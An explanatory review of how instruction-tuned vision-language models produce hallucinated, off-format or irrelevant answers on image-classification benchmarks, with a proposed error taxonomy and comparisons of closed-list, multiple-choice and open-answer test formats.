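# Hallucination and irrelevant output in instruction-tuned vision-language models: how to recognise it, measure it and explain differences between model families

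## How instruction-tuned vision-language models answer, and what counts as hallucination

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in free text. Instruction tuning trains it to do what a user asks, using example requests that are each paired with an image and the desired reply. LLaVA, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and InternVL are well-known open examples. Papers also call such systems multimodal large language models (MLLMs), large multimodal models (LMMs) or large vision-language models (LVLMs). People use them to describe photographs, read documents, answer questions about charts and sort pictures into categories.

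Instruction-tuned vision-language models fail in some ways that older image-recognition software could not. A model may mention an object that is not in the picture, answer outside the options in the prompt, or produce text unrelated to the question. Researchers call much of this "hallucination", but the meaning of the word varies from paper to paper. The differences matter most on classification benchmarks, which are collections of images with official labels. An answer may be marked wrong there because the model made something up, because the reply had the wrong form, because the marking program failed to match a good answer to its label, or because the official label was mistaken. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of these models' reported weakness at classification to flawed test procedures and bad labels.

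### From picture to words

A user gives a vision-language model a photograph of a ginger cat asleep on a red sofa and asks, "Which animal is in the picture? Answer with one word from this list: cat, dog, fox, rabbit." Most open models process the photograph and the request with three parts in sequence.

The vision encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content. The connector, often a network of two layers, converts these vectors into the kind that the language model takes as input. For text, the language model splits the words into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The converted patch vectors join these embeddings in the model's input. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), they enter the context "like the embedding of any other token".

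Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the arrangement compactly. For a picture x, a question q and an answer a,

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

where E is the encoder, P the connector, f the language model and emb(q) the embeddings of the question; the semicolon joins two sequences end to end. The parts can differ enormously in size. Lee and colleagues joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion, through a connector of 50 million.

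The language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the joined sequence (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025, *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*). The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a stop token. In the cat example, this may happen after one word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the picture, the question and the tokens already written.

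Some connectors transform the patch vectors directly, as in LLaVA, while others use trainable query vectors to gather information from the patches, as in InstructBLIP (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*). A few models have no separately pretrained encoder. Fuyu-8B, for instance, feeds raw image patches to the language model through a single linear layer.

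An ordinary image classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the highest output. A classifier whose classes are the four animals might call the cat a fox, but it cannot answer "sofa" or write a paragraph. In a vision-language model, the list of labels is just more text in the context. It makes the listed words more likely but rules nothing out, so "kitten" and "The" both keep some probability. Kisel and colleagues saw no answers from outside the list when the prompt offered a few options, but found them more often as the list grew. A tester can prevent such answers with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that does not continue a listed label. Kisel and colleagues consider this resource-intensive and repair the answers afterwards instead.

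The language model has also learned which words tend to follow which. To measure how well a model can answer from this alone, Lee and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 on the same questions with and without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions that come with pictures, random guessing would score 12.2%. The model scored 42.3% without the pictures and 56.8% with them. On the related MMMU benchmark, adding the pictures raised accuracy in accounting from 36.7% to 56.7% but lowered it slightly in art, from 63.3% to 56.7%. A correct answer is therefore rather weak evidence that the model used the picture.

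A wrong answer is equally weak evidence that the encoder missed something. Lee and colleagues examined GLM-5.2's internal vectors for a photo of a dog on grass. A linear classifier could tell object from background in the connector's output with an AUC of 0.96 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), and all 78 layers of the language model together added at most 0.03. This is one model and a very easy scene, but it shows that the information can be present before the language model processes the image, so errors can still arise as the language model produces its answer.

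### Training

Developers usually start with an encoder trained on captioned images and a language model trained to predict text. *V-GIFT* (2026) describes the common recipe for joining them with a connector. In the first stage, alignment, developers keep the encoder and the language model fixed and train only the connector, using a large number of captioned images, to raise the probability of each next word of the true caption. In the second stage, instruction tuning, they train the connector and the language model, and in some recipes the encoder too, on examples that each consist of a picture, an instruction and a response.

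Current developers add more training at both ends of this process. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes about 67 billion tokens of connector-only alignment, followed by roughly 2.1 trillion tokens of training in which every part of the model changes. Instruction tuning uses only about 1.2 million examples, a third of them without images. The developers then train the language model on the outputs of a stronger one, using text alone, and finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The instruction examples are a tiny share of the total training data, but they strongly influence what an answer looks like. Bai and colleagues point out that immediately after alignment, a model still cannot follow instructions about images.

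Anyone with the weights can continue training a model, for example to adapt it to medical scans. Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared two ways of doing this with LLaVA that need little compute. One trains only the connector, while the other also adjusts the language model using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns a small correction to it, the product of two narrow matrices.

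Training only the connector can change how the language model writes, even though its weights stay fixed. Lee and colleagues first trained their connectors on conversations in which the space for reasoning was empty, and the combined models largely stopped writing out their reasoning. A later round of reinforcement learning brought it back.

### The contrastive yardstick

Researchers often judge how well a vision-language model recognises things by comparing it with a contrastive image-text model, which scores how well an image and a phrase match and writes no text. The best known is CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. It trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs and learned to give the true pairs a higher similarity than mismatched ones.

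That is enough to classify pictures without any training on the task, which is what "zero-shot" means. For the cat, the tester runs the photograph through the image encoder and the four class names through the text encoder, usually inside a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". The answer is the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. The tester can add "hamster" to the options by encoding one more phrase, without retraining the model. The answer is always on the list because CLIP only ranks the phrases it is given.

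The comparison is attractive because many vision-language models contain an encoder of exactly this kind. If the encoder classifies an image correctly by itself and the full model does not, something went wrong after the encoder. Zhai and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 for four models on four small image datasets, and most of the models fell short of their own encoders. (InstructBLIP, slightly ahead on one dataset, was the exception.)

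The gap in classification accuracy between a vision-language model and its encoder persists in newer models. Qwen3-VL's encoder started out as SigLIP 2, a later relative of CLIP. On 31,250 images from ImageNet, the standard classification dataset, Kisel and colleagues measured 83.3% for a SigLIP 2 model of the size that Qwen3-VL uses by default, and 68.7% for the largest Qwen3-VL in its best test format. SigLIP 2 only had to rank class names, whereas Qwen3-VL had to write an answer that a matching procedure then assigned to a class. Some of the gap surely comes from this extra step and some may come from weaker recognition, but the two scores alone don't show how much each contributes. Qwen3-VL's developers also trained the encoder further, so it is now somewhat different from the original SigLIP 2.

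### One photograph, several faults

Suppose the model, given the image of the ginger cat and the four permitted words, answers "cat, playing with a ball of wool" when the image shows no wool. The wool is a hallucination, meaning output that the image contradicts or does not support.

Irrelevant output does not answer the request, whether or not it is true of the image. For example, if the model writes "Cats sleep for most of the day," the sentence is true and suits the picture, but it is irrelevant because the user didn't ask for it.

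The answer "kitten" names the animal well enough, but a strict marking program rejects it because it is not one of the four words. This is a format failure, which means the answer does not have the form the test requires. An answer that is not one of the permitted labels is called an out-of-list answer. Other format failures include giving two labels when the prompt asked for one, or never reaching an answer.

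Format failures can distort a benchmark score. Lee and colleagues trained GLM-5.2's connector on single images only, then tested the model on questions from the BLINK perception benchmark that require comparing several images. The scoring program could find no answer in 44.5% of responses, compared with 1.7% when the images were left out, and in those cases it chose an option at random. The reported accuracy of 39.6%, barely above the 37.1% expected from guessing, therefore counts many of the program's random choices as the model's answers.

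The last fault is a wrong label in the benchmark. If an annotator recorded the ginger cat as a fox, a model that correctly answers "cat" loses the point. When the model itself wrongly picks "fox" from the list, the error is better called misclassification. Strictly, it also meets the definition of hallucination, since the image contradicts the answer. But a plain classifier makes the same mistake, and hardly anyone would call that hallucination, so it makes sense to count misclassifications separately.

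### One word, several definitions

Published definitions do not follow these distinctions. Bai and colleagues define hallucination as text that does not match the visual content, whether in an object's category, its attributes, or its relation to other objects. They also count failing to mention something that is there as a mismatch, though they note that researchers pay it less attention. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, add contradictions of established world knowledge, giving the example of a model that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Verb Mirage*, use a still broader definition, which includes content that is irrelevant or nonsensical given the prompt or the image and would therefore cover the remark about sleeping cats.

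Zhai and colleagues call misclassification "incorrect prediction" but count extra text and extra labels as hallucination. For a picture officially labelled "aquarium fish", InstructBLIP wrote "a picture of a fish in a tank". This is a reasonable description, but they class it as hallucination because the extra words are hard to verify and go beyond the request. In another case, the model LENS gave eight class names when the prompt asked for one. Kisel and colleagues report that the literature often uses "hallucination" for any answer outside the list, which would include "kitten".

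Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, ask the tester to name a reference for what is true, say which part of it the model can access, and set a rule for conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. If the photograph is the reference, the ball of wool is a hallucination, but "kitten" may well not be. Ignoring an instruction while getting the facts right is a separate kind of error. The paper's definition is stricter than most because a claim must be false, not just unsupported, to count as a hallucination. If the model adds that the cat's name is Oscar, Liu and colleagues would mark the claim unknown because the photograph doesn't show the name, whereas a definition that includes unsupported content would count it as a hallucination.

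Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things, and readers cannot convert one into the other without the raw answers.

### Model families

Much of the literature compares model families, which are groups of models from one developer that share a design and training recipe. Qwen3-VL, for example, comes in six sizes, from 2 to 235 billion parameters. Models from different families usually differ in more than one part.

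| Model | Vision encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | CLIP | one linear layer | LLaMA-based |
| InstructBLIP (2023) | CLIP-type | trainable queries | LLaMA-based or Flan-T5 |
| Qwen-VL (2023) | CLIP-type | trainable queries | Qwen |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | SigLIP 2, trained further | two-layer network, plus links into early layers | Qwen3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 (2026) | OneVision-Encoder | two-layer network | Qwen3 |

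Model families also differ in their training data, and the design can change between models in the same family. The first Qwen-VL gathered visual information with trainable queries, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. Its successor Qwen3-VL uses a two-layer network and also adds visual vectors inside the first three layers of the language model. Qwen3.5 drops those added vectors and changes the language model's attention layers, according to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026). The 8-billion-parameter model in *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) takes its language model from the Qwen3 line, so in that respect it is closer to Qwen3-VL than to the original LLaVA.

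This makes it hard to attribute a difference between families to any one part. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, LENS came last on every dataset. They suspected its language model, Flan-T5, because the other three models used LLaMA and LENS's encoder was not notably weak. But LENS also differed from the others in other ways, and Zhai and colleagues called for further experiments before drawing a firm conclusion.

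## Sorting wrong answers into kinds

In 2023, Zhai and colleagues made an early attempt to sort the wrong answers that vision-language models give on classification benchmarks. They were testing for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new, so they compared each of four models with its own vision encoder. The models are now several generations old and the sorting scheme has serious problems, but the paper includes real outputs next to the official labels, so it is still useful for working out a better scheme.

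### The EMT test

Zhai and colleagues named their test EMT, for "Evaluating MulTimodality". It treats a vision-language model as an ordinary image classifier and has four steps:

1. Show the model an image from a classification dataset.
2. Ask it to classify the image, with the dataset's labels in the prompt.
3. Give the reply and the official label to GPT-3.5, which sees only the text, and ask whether the reply is right.
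4. Report the share of replies that GPT-3.5 accepts.

The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and miniImagenet (100 classes taken from ImageNet). The CIFAR-10 prompt asked what the object in the image was and added "Please only answer a single object in", followed by airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The MNIST prompt asked for a single number from 0 to 9.

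Zhai and colleagues then read the replies and named three problems. These come from the models as released, not from the version of LLaVA they trained further. An *incorrect prediction* is a misclassification, as when LLaVA read a handwritten 0 as an 8. An *intrinsic hallucination* is output that contradicts the source. For example, LENS, a system that adds visual modules to a language model without training it further, answered one CIFAR-10 image with only "airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse." An *extrinsic hallucination* is output with no verifiable connection to the source, such as InstructBLIP's fish in a tank.

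The appendix contains odder replies. LENS output "bird" for an orchid, a dolphin, a mushroom, a girl and a boy. Otter, an instruction-tuned model with the same type of encoder as LLaVA, labelled a handwritten 2 as a letter. InstructBLIP tended to produce captions instead of the requested labels. Its descriptions of two street signs included "for st. catherine's street" and "says arkansas on it". For a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders, it described a ladybug on a tree branch. For an African hunting dog, it described a dog in front of a forest "with a sign that says walker hound". The sign didn't exist, and the model probably copied the words from the prompt, which included walker hound because it is another miniImagenet class.

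### Intrinsic, extrinsic and the wrong source

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from research on text. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to machine translation, where "hallucination" first meant a translation unrelated to the original, and then to automatic summaries. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the definitions that the EMT study borrowed. If a news article reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the article. A summary of an article about a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic hallucination if it adds that China has started clinical trials and the article doesn't mention China. The added claim may still be true, and Ji and colleagues point out that such additions can even be helpful.

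They apply the distinction to image captions, using the example of a photograph of a chest of drawers. A caption that puts a football on top, where there is none, is intrinsic. A caption that mentions letters inside the closed drawers is extrinsic, since nobody can tell from the picture whether they are there.

The EMT examples fit these definitions badly. LENS's reply lists eight labels in the order of the prompt and breaks off two short of the end, so it is hard to read as a claim that the picture shows an airplane, an automobile, a bird and so on, which would contradict the image. Zhai and colleagues justify the classification by noting that the prompt explicitly called for a single object, but that means the list contradicts the instruction rather than the image. LLaVA's answer of 8 does contradict the image and would count as intrinsic under the borrowed definition, yet Zhai and colleagues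 classify it as "incorrect prediction".

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) counts broken instructions as hallucination, in a category called instruction inconsistency. In its example, a model is asked to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and replies that the capital of France is Paris. Because such replies can be true, a hallucination rate that includes this category mixes true statements that ignore the request with false ones. Bai and colleagues instead judge everything against the picture, so their scheme has no place for a recited list of labels.

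The fish in the tank is an even weaker example of hallucination. The class is called "aquarium fish", so there is a fair chance that the photograph shows a fish in a tank, and anyone who has the photograph can check. The extra words go beyond the request, but that concerns the form of the answer.

The discussion of failures gives one example of each kind and no counts, so it can't show how much of the models' poor performance came from invented content and how much from answers in the wrong form.

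### Five questions to ask of an answer

A more useful procedure keeps the instruction, the image and the official label apart, and checks the answer against each of them in turn.

1. **Does it answer the question?** If not, it is irrelevant output. Reciting the list belongs here because it chooses nothing. A refusal such as "I don't know" also fails, but deserves its own count, since it may be the honest reply.
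2. **Is it in the allowed form?** If not, it is a format failure, as InstructBLIP's captions are. The tester should decide beforehand whether harmless wrapping such as "The object is" matters. In the table below it does not.
3. **Does the image support it?** If the only false part is the name of the main object, the fault is misclassification. Any other false or unsupported claim is a hallucination. It is worth noting which of the two applies, and here the old distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic does some work.
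4. **Is it the expected label?** The tester should allow for synonyms. If the image supports the answer and it still isn't the expected label, the benchmark may be at fault, or the picture may contain several things.
5. **Is it specific enough?** "Dog" is true of an African hunting dog but does not identify it.

The tester should continue after a "no" wherever there is still something to check. Otherwise InstructBLIP's caption about the ladybug would count only as a format failure, and nobody would notice that the animal was wrong. Because one answer can then count under several faults, the totals will overlap, so it is best to report each as a share of all answers.

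| Output | Official label | Answers? | Form? | Supported? | Expected label? | Specific? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA: 8 | 0 | yes | yes | no | no | – | misclassification |
| LENS: eight labels in order | one CIFAR-10 class | no | no | – | – | – | irrelevant output |
| LENS: "bird" | orchid | yes | no | no | no | – | misclassification, out of list |
| Otter: "The object is a letter." | 2 | yes | no | no | no | – | misclassification, out of list |
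| Otter: "Number 4." | 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| InstructBLIP: fish in a tank | aquarium_fish | yes | no | if there is a tank | yes | yes | format failure |
| InstructBLIP: sign says "arkansas" | street_sign | yes | no | if the sign says so | yes | yes | format failure, perhaps hallucination |
| InstructBLIP: ladybug on a branch | harvestman | yes | no | no | no | – | format failure, misclassification |
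| InstructBLIP: dog, and a "walker hound" sign | African_hunting_dog | yes | no | dog yes, sign very doubtful | no | no | format failure, probable hallucination, too general |

"Bird" fails on form because CIFAR-100, unlike CIFAR-10, has no class of that name. LENS also gave this answer for five quite different pictures, which the table cannot show. That suggests the answer hardly depended on the image. A tester has to look at many answers together to see this, but counting how often each one occurs is usually enough.

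The third question takes the most work to answer because a person or another model has to look at the picture. In EMT, GPT-3.5 only compared the reply with the label, so it could not tell whether a sign said "arkansas".

A newer example shows why the third and fourth questions need separate answers. Kisel and colleagues describe an ImageNet photograph with the official label "breakwater". Their own annotators labelled it "albatross" and "mountain", and GPT-4o answered "seagull". ImageNet has no seagull class, and they present this as a case where a fixed list forces a label onto an object it does not cover. GPT-4o's answer is outside the list and matches neither the official label nor the annotators' labels, but it may well be the best description of the bird.

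### What each fault costs

Someone who asks for one word and gets a sentence about a fish in a tank loses a second or two. Given the same sentence, a program that files photographs by label may drop the record or misfile it, so in automated use a format failure can do as much harm as a wrong answer. Developers can often repair the output afterwards, though, because it contains the information they need. Irrelevant output can't be repaired this way because that information is missing, but a reader notices it at once.

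Hallucination is worse because it looks like a good answer. Ji and colleagues note that hallucinated text reads fluently and is hard to spot at first glance. Someone who relies on the reply without looking at the picture, for instance to work out a photograph's location, cannot spot it at all. Misclassification does the same harm as in any other classifier, and a tester can at least use a labelled dataset to estimate how often it happens.

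A wrong benchmark label does not harm the user directly, although it may lead them to choose the wrong model. An answer that is too general is true but may be useless, for example to someone asking which of two similar mushrooms is edible. People seem to mind over-general answers less than false ones. Bai and colleagues report that human judges in the LSMDC challenge, a contest in describing film clips, cared more about correctness than specificity. This is a good reason to count over-general answers separately from false ones.

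### Which faults remain in newer models

The best recent evidence on form comes from Kisel and colleagues, who put 1,000 ImageNet class names in the prompt and counted the answers that were not among them. Among the 2025 models, the share was 0.9% for InternVL3.5 and 10.5% for Qwen3-VL. Among the 2024 models, it was 5.3% for GPT-4o and 26.8% for LLaVA-OneVision. The rates also depend on how the test is run. Qwen3-VL received ten images per request, and in a trial on 625 images it gave 61 out-of-list answers with this setup, compared with 28 when it received one image at a time.

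Kisel and colleagues sorted these answers by their wording. Depending on the model, 22% to 36% were part of some listed name. A few matched another published list of ImageNet names, and 6% of GPT-4o's were refusals. They call the rest "wrong", and these made up more than half of the answers for every model. But "wrong" only means that the wording fitted none of the other groups. Qwen3-VL's answer "camera lens" for a picture labelled "lens cap" would count as "wrong", although the lens was the dominant object.

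They also replaced each out-of-list answer with the listed name closest in meaning and checked whether that name was correct. For Qwen3-VL, they report that it was correct in 38.75% of cases. This includes 325 images that have no correct ImageNet label, which their scoring counts as correct whatever the model answers. Without those images, the figure is 32% for Qwen3-VL and ranges from 21% (InternVL3.5) to 40% (LLaVA-OneVision) for the other models.

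We can use their counts to calculate what share of each model's errors was of each kind. The table uses their corrected labels and leaves out images with no valid label. The figures are rounded.

| Model | Wrong choice from the list | Out of list, closest name correct | Out of list, closest name wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 6% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL | 67% | 11% | 23% |
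| LLaVA-OneVision | 47% | 21% | 31% |

For three of the four models, most errors were plain misclassifications. When a model has to answer with a bare class name, outright inventions can appear only in the last column, which also contains reasonable answers such as "camera lens". So on this test, fabrication explains at most about a quarter of Qwen3-VL's errors and almost none of InternVL3.5's. The split is approximate because a vague answer can match the right name by luck and the corrected labels still contain mistakes.

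Some misclassifications have little to do with generating text. Annotators saw a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble in one picture, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL both answered "scuba diver". The largest SigLIP 2 model gave the same answer, although it only ranks class names and cannot generate text.

A test that asks for a class name gives a model little room to invent details, so a low rate of invention on such a test is not evidence about captions or longer answers. Models still invent text on signs, for example. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) found that they often give plausible but wrong readings of text in photographs. Its benchmark, TextHalu-Bench, includes meaningless text, which a model cannot read correctly by guessing a likely word. InstructBLIP's answer "arkansas" would be much the same fault if the sign said something else.

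Over-general answers are very common when the prompt gives no list of possible answers. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) separates answers that are correct but generic from answers that are specific but wrong by finding cases where two automatic scores disagree. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale. The language model Llama3-72B compares each answer with the official label and classifies it as wrong, a refusal, generic ("dog" for a samoyed), less specific ("warbler" for a golden-winged warbler), specific, or more specific than the label.

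On photographs of cars and aircraft labelled by exact vehicle model, 74.5% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's answers were generic and only 8.1% were wrong. On flowers, food and pets, 39.4% were generic and 15.4% were wrong. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 gave 30.6% generic answers, 27.9% wrong answers and 20.7% refusals on flowers, food and pets. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would hide most of these differences.

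Much of the vagueness comes from habit rather than lack of knowledge. When Angheben and colleagues let Qwen2.5-VL answer 64 times and kept the best answer, the share of generic answers for cars and aircraft fell to 24.6%. That overstates what the model knows, because the judge had the official label when picking the best answer, so lucky guesses counted. Better evidence comes from their training experiment, which used 3,000 bird photographs and rewarded answers at least as informative as the model's best attempt at the same picture. Generic answers for cars and aircraft then fell to 5.1%, even though bird photographs can hardly have taught the model about aircraft.

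Wrong answers rose from 8.1% to 14.5% at the same time. Adding "Be specific" to the prompt had a similar but smaller effect, reducing generic answers to 45.6% and raising wrong ones to 11.0%. A model that gives vaguer answers can look more accurate than one that gives specific answers, so a fair comparison has to report the shares of both generic and wrong answers.

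## Choosing the form of a classification test

A tester who wants a vision-language model to classify pictures can put the question in three common forms. Take an ImageNet photograph with the official label "computer keyboard":

| Form | Sample prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-list | What is the main object in this image? Write one name from this list and nothing else: tench, goldfish, … (1,000 names) | computer keyboard |
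| Multiple-choice | What is the main object in this image? A. pizza B. suspension bridge C. computer keyboard D. espresso. Answer with one letter. | C |
| Open-answer | What is the main object in this image? Give the most specific name you can. | no fixed wording |

A closed-list test puts every allowed label in the prompt. A multiple-choice test offers the right label and a few wrong ones, known as distractors. An open-answer test gives no list, so the tester has to match the reply to a label afterwards.

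Papers use other names for these forms. Kisel and colleagues call the closed-list test "closed-world" and the open-answer test "open-world". *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* (Garosi, Farina and colleagues, 2026) uses "multiple-choice question" for a prompt that lists every class in the dataset, even when there are 397. Because the names vary, the number of labels in the prompt is more informative than the name of the test.

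### What each form can catch

A closed-list test, which includes every class name in the prompt, most closely resembles ordinary classification. The model can confuse a keyboard with any of the other 999 classes or ignore the list altogether, and the tester can count both errors. However, the list can be too long for some models. The ImageNet names take up more than 10,000 tokens, according to *Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), while models built on the language model Vicuna-1.5 accept fewer than 4,096. The list also reveals the expected level of detail. A model that would normally say "keyboard" can copy "computer keyboard" from the prompt, so the tester can't tell how vague its answer would have been without the list.

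With only four options, models almost never answer outside the list, and scoring is easy because the reply is a single letter. But a model that cannot tell a computer keyboard from a typewriter keyboard will lose a point only if "typewriter keyboard" is among the options. If the other options are pizza, a bridge and coffee, it can find the right answer by elimination. Random guessing is also right a quarter of the time.

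If the layout of the options reveals the correct answer, a model can answer without the image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a control test on volume in which each question listed five values in order of size and the correct one was always third. Accuracy was on average 39 points higher than when the same questions had open answers. Gemma4-31B scored 100% without the images by choosing the third option every time.

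An open question gives the model no list of labels to choose from, so an out-of-list rate would be meaningless. The tester sees the model's own wording, including answers that are too general and unrequested details. The model may also name something other than the labelled object. Liu and colleagues decided against open questions partly because LLaVA-OneVision would answer "person" where the ImageNet label was "bikini", which is not really a recognition failure. The score also depends heavily on answer matching, the rule that turns free text into a benchmark label.

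### The same pictures in different forms

Kisel and colleagues published a direct comparison of all three forms in March 2026. They tested GPT-4o and four open models (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, LLaVA-OneVision and PaliGemma 2) on 31,250 validation images from 625 ImageNet classes. They left out most wild animals, which non-experts struggle to label. Their annotators relabelled all the images, and they scored each answer against both the original and the corrected labels. They gave PaliGemma 2 only the open-answer test because the full list of classes did not fit into its input.

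For multiple choice they drew one image per class, 625 in all, and offered four options. They repeated each test with the options in a different order, and picked the distractors in three ways:

- at random;
- by similarity of name, as measured by the language model BERT;
- from the classes that EVA-02, a conventional ImageNet classifier, tends to confuse with the right one.

Things with similar names do not always look alike. For "computer keyboard", BERT finds "typewriter keyboard" and "laptop computer", which are hard to rule out, but for "lens cap" it finds "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are easier to rule out.

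The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the original labels on these 625 images. The last column shows results for the closed-list test, where any answer outside the list counts as wrong.

| Model | Random distractors | Similar names | Classifier's confusions | All 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 74.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6 | 92.7 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
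| Qwen3-VL | 99.3 | 93.1 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3 | 88.6 | 79.9 | 42.6 |

On the same pictures, GPT-4o gets about one in 260 wrong in the easiest test and one in four in the hardest. With random distractors, the four models score within half a point of each other, and LLaVA-OneVision looks as good as GPT-4o. With the full list, LLaVA-OneVision is 32 points behind GPT-4o. A four-option test with random distractors is therefore nearly useless for ranking models of this quality on ImageNet.

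Out-of-list answers explain only part of the drop in the last column. GPT-4o gave about 30 of them per run. Even if all of them had been right, it would have scored 79.5%, far below the 90.7% it reached with the hardest distractors. LLaVA-OneVision gave 168, and the same calculation gives it 69.4%, compared with 79.9% with the hardest distractors. The rest of the drop must come from the larger number of options or the length of the prompt.

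The 99.6% is also suspicious because the annotators rejected the original label for 88 of the 625 images, yet GPT-4o chose that label almost every time, presumably because the random alternatives were even worse. Easy distractors can thus hide mistakes in the benchmark as well as the model's.

Kisel and colleagues also compared the closed-list and open-answer forms on the full set of 31,250 images, matching each open answer to the class name closest in meaning. Scored against the original labels, listing the classes raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.9% to 75.4% and InternVL3.5's from 59.2% to 64.1%. But it lowered Qwen3-VL's from 68.7% to 63.9% and LLaVA-OneVision's from 62.0% to 43.4%. LLaVA-OneVision therefore scores higher than InternVL3.5 without the list but about 21 points lower with it.

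Much of LLaVA-OneVision's drop in score comes from its many out-of-list answers. Replacing them with the closest listed names raises its score to 52.7%. This is still well below 62.0%, so the long list seems to harm the model's choices in other ways too.

### The dispute over CLIP

The form of the test largely explains why two papers from 2024 reached opposite conclusions. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, tested ten models on four datasets and found that most scored far below CLIP. With all the ImageNet labels in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 60.6% and CLIP 74.8%. The open models could not take such a long prompt, and the best of them scored 32.3% in the open-answer form. An answer counted as right if it contained the official label. There were exceptions, such as a flower dataset on which GPT-4 Turbo scored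 79.9% and CLIP 76.0%.

(Kisel and colleagues write that this study's closed-list test stopped at 100 classes. That fits its experiments on list length, but its main results include full-list ImageNet scores for three proprietary models.)

In December 2024, Liu and colleagues replied that recent models had caught up. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 97.4% on ImageNet, between CLIP at 96.3% and SigLIP at 97.7%. But they had turned ImageNet into a multiple-choice test with 26 options, one for each letter of the alphabet, of which 25 were random distractors. CLIP and SigLIP chose from the same 26 names. This treats the models equally, but it brings every good model's score closer to 100%. CLIP scores more than 20 points higher than it did against the full list.

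When Liu and colleagues made the distractors harder by using the 25 classes with the most similar names, Qwen2-VL lost 2.3 points, which they considered slight. Kisel and colleagues measured similarity the same way but used four options, and found losses from 3.8 points (GPT-4o) to 10.7 points (LLaVA-OneVision). All four models lost more points when the distractors were classes that EVA-02 confused with the correct one.

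The form can't be the whole explanation, though, because both groups also tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. It scored 82.0% against CLIP's 97.5% when Zhang and colleagues gave it 20 classes to choose from, and 76.3% against CLIP's 96.3% when Liu and colleagues gave it 26. The two papers' results therefore agree fairly well under similar conditions, and the older model was much worse than CLIP in both. Newer models had really improved by the end of 2024, but a 26-option test can't establish that they would also match CLIP on a long list.

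Garosi and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL the complete class list for each of ten datasets, and it averaged 61.3%, compared with 72.9% for a large CLIP model. On Stanford Cars, it scored 16.4% with all 196 classes listed, whereas Liu and colleagues had earlier reported 96.9% with 26 options.

Some of this gap is probably due to format. Garosi and colleagues looked for the class name in the reply, and the Stanford Cars labels combine make, model and year, so a reply can easily leave out part of the label. When they put 16 labelled photographs similar to the test picture into the prompt, Qwen2-VL's score on cars rose to 83.1%. Its average over the ten datasets rose to 79.0%, close to the 79.8% that CLIP reached with its own labelled examples. Such examples show what an answer should look like, but they may also contain the right label. Qwen2-VL was doing more than copying, though, since taking the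 most common label among the 16 most similar pictures gave only 54.5% on cars.

The examples have to be relevant. With 16 labelled pictures chosen at random, Qwen2-VL's average fell from 61.3% to 12.6%.

### Smaller choices with large effects

The number of labels affects accuracy even within one form. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 94.3% with two labels to 46.6% with 100 on ImageNet, and from 78.5% to 1.0% on Stanford Cars. Accuracy falls more slowly in stronger models. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL's fell from 99.5% with four options to 97.4% with 26.

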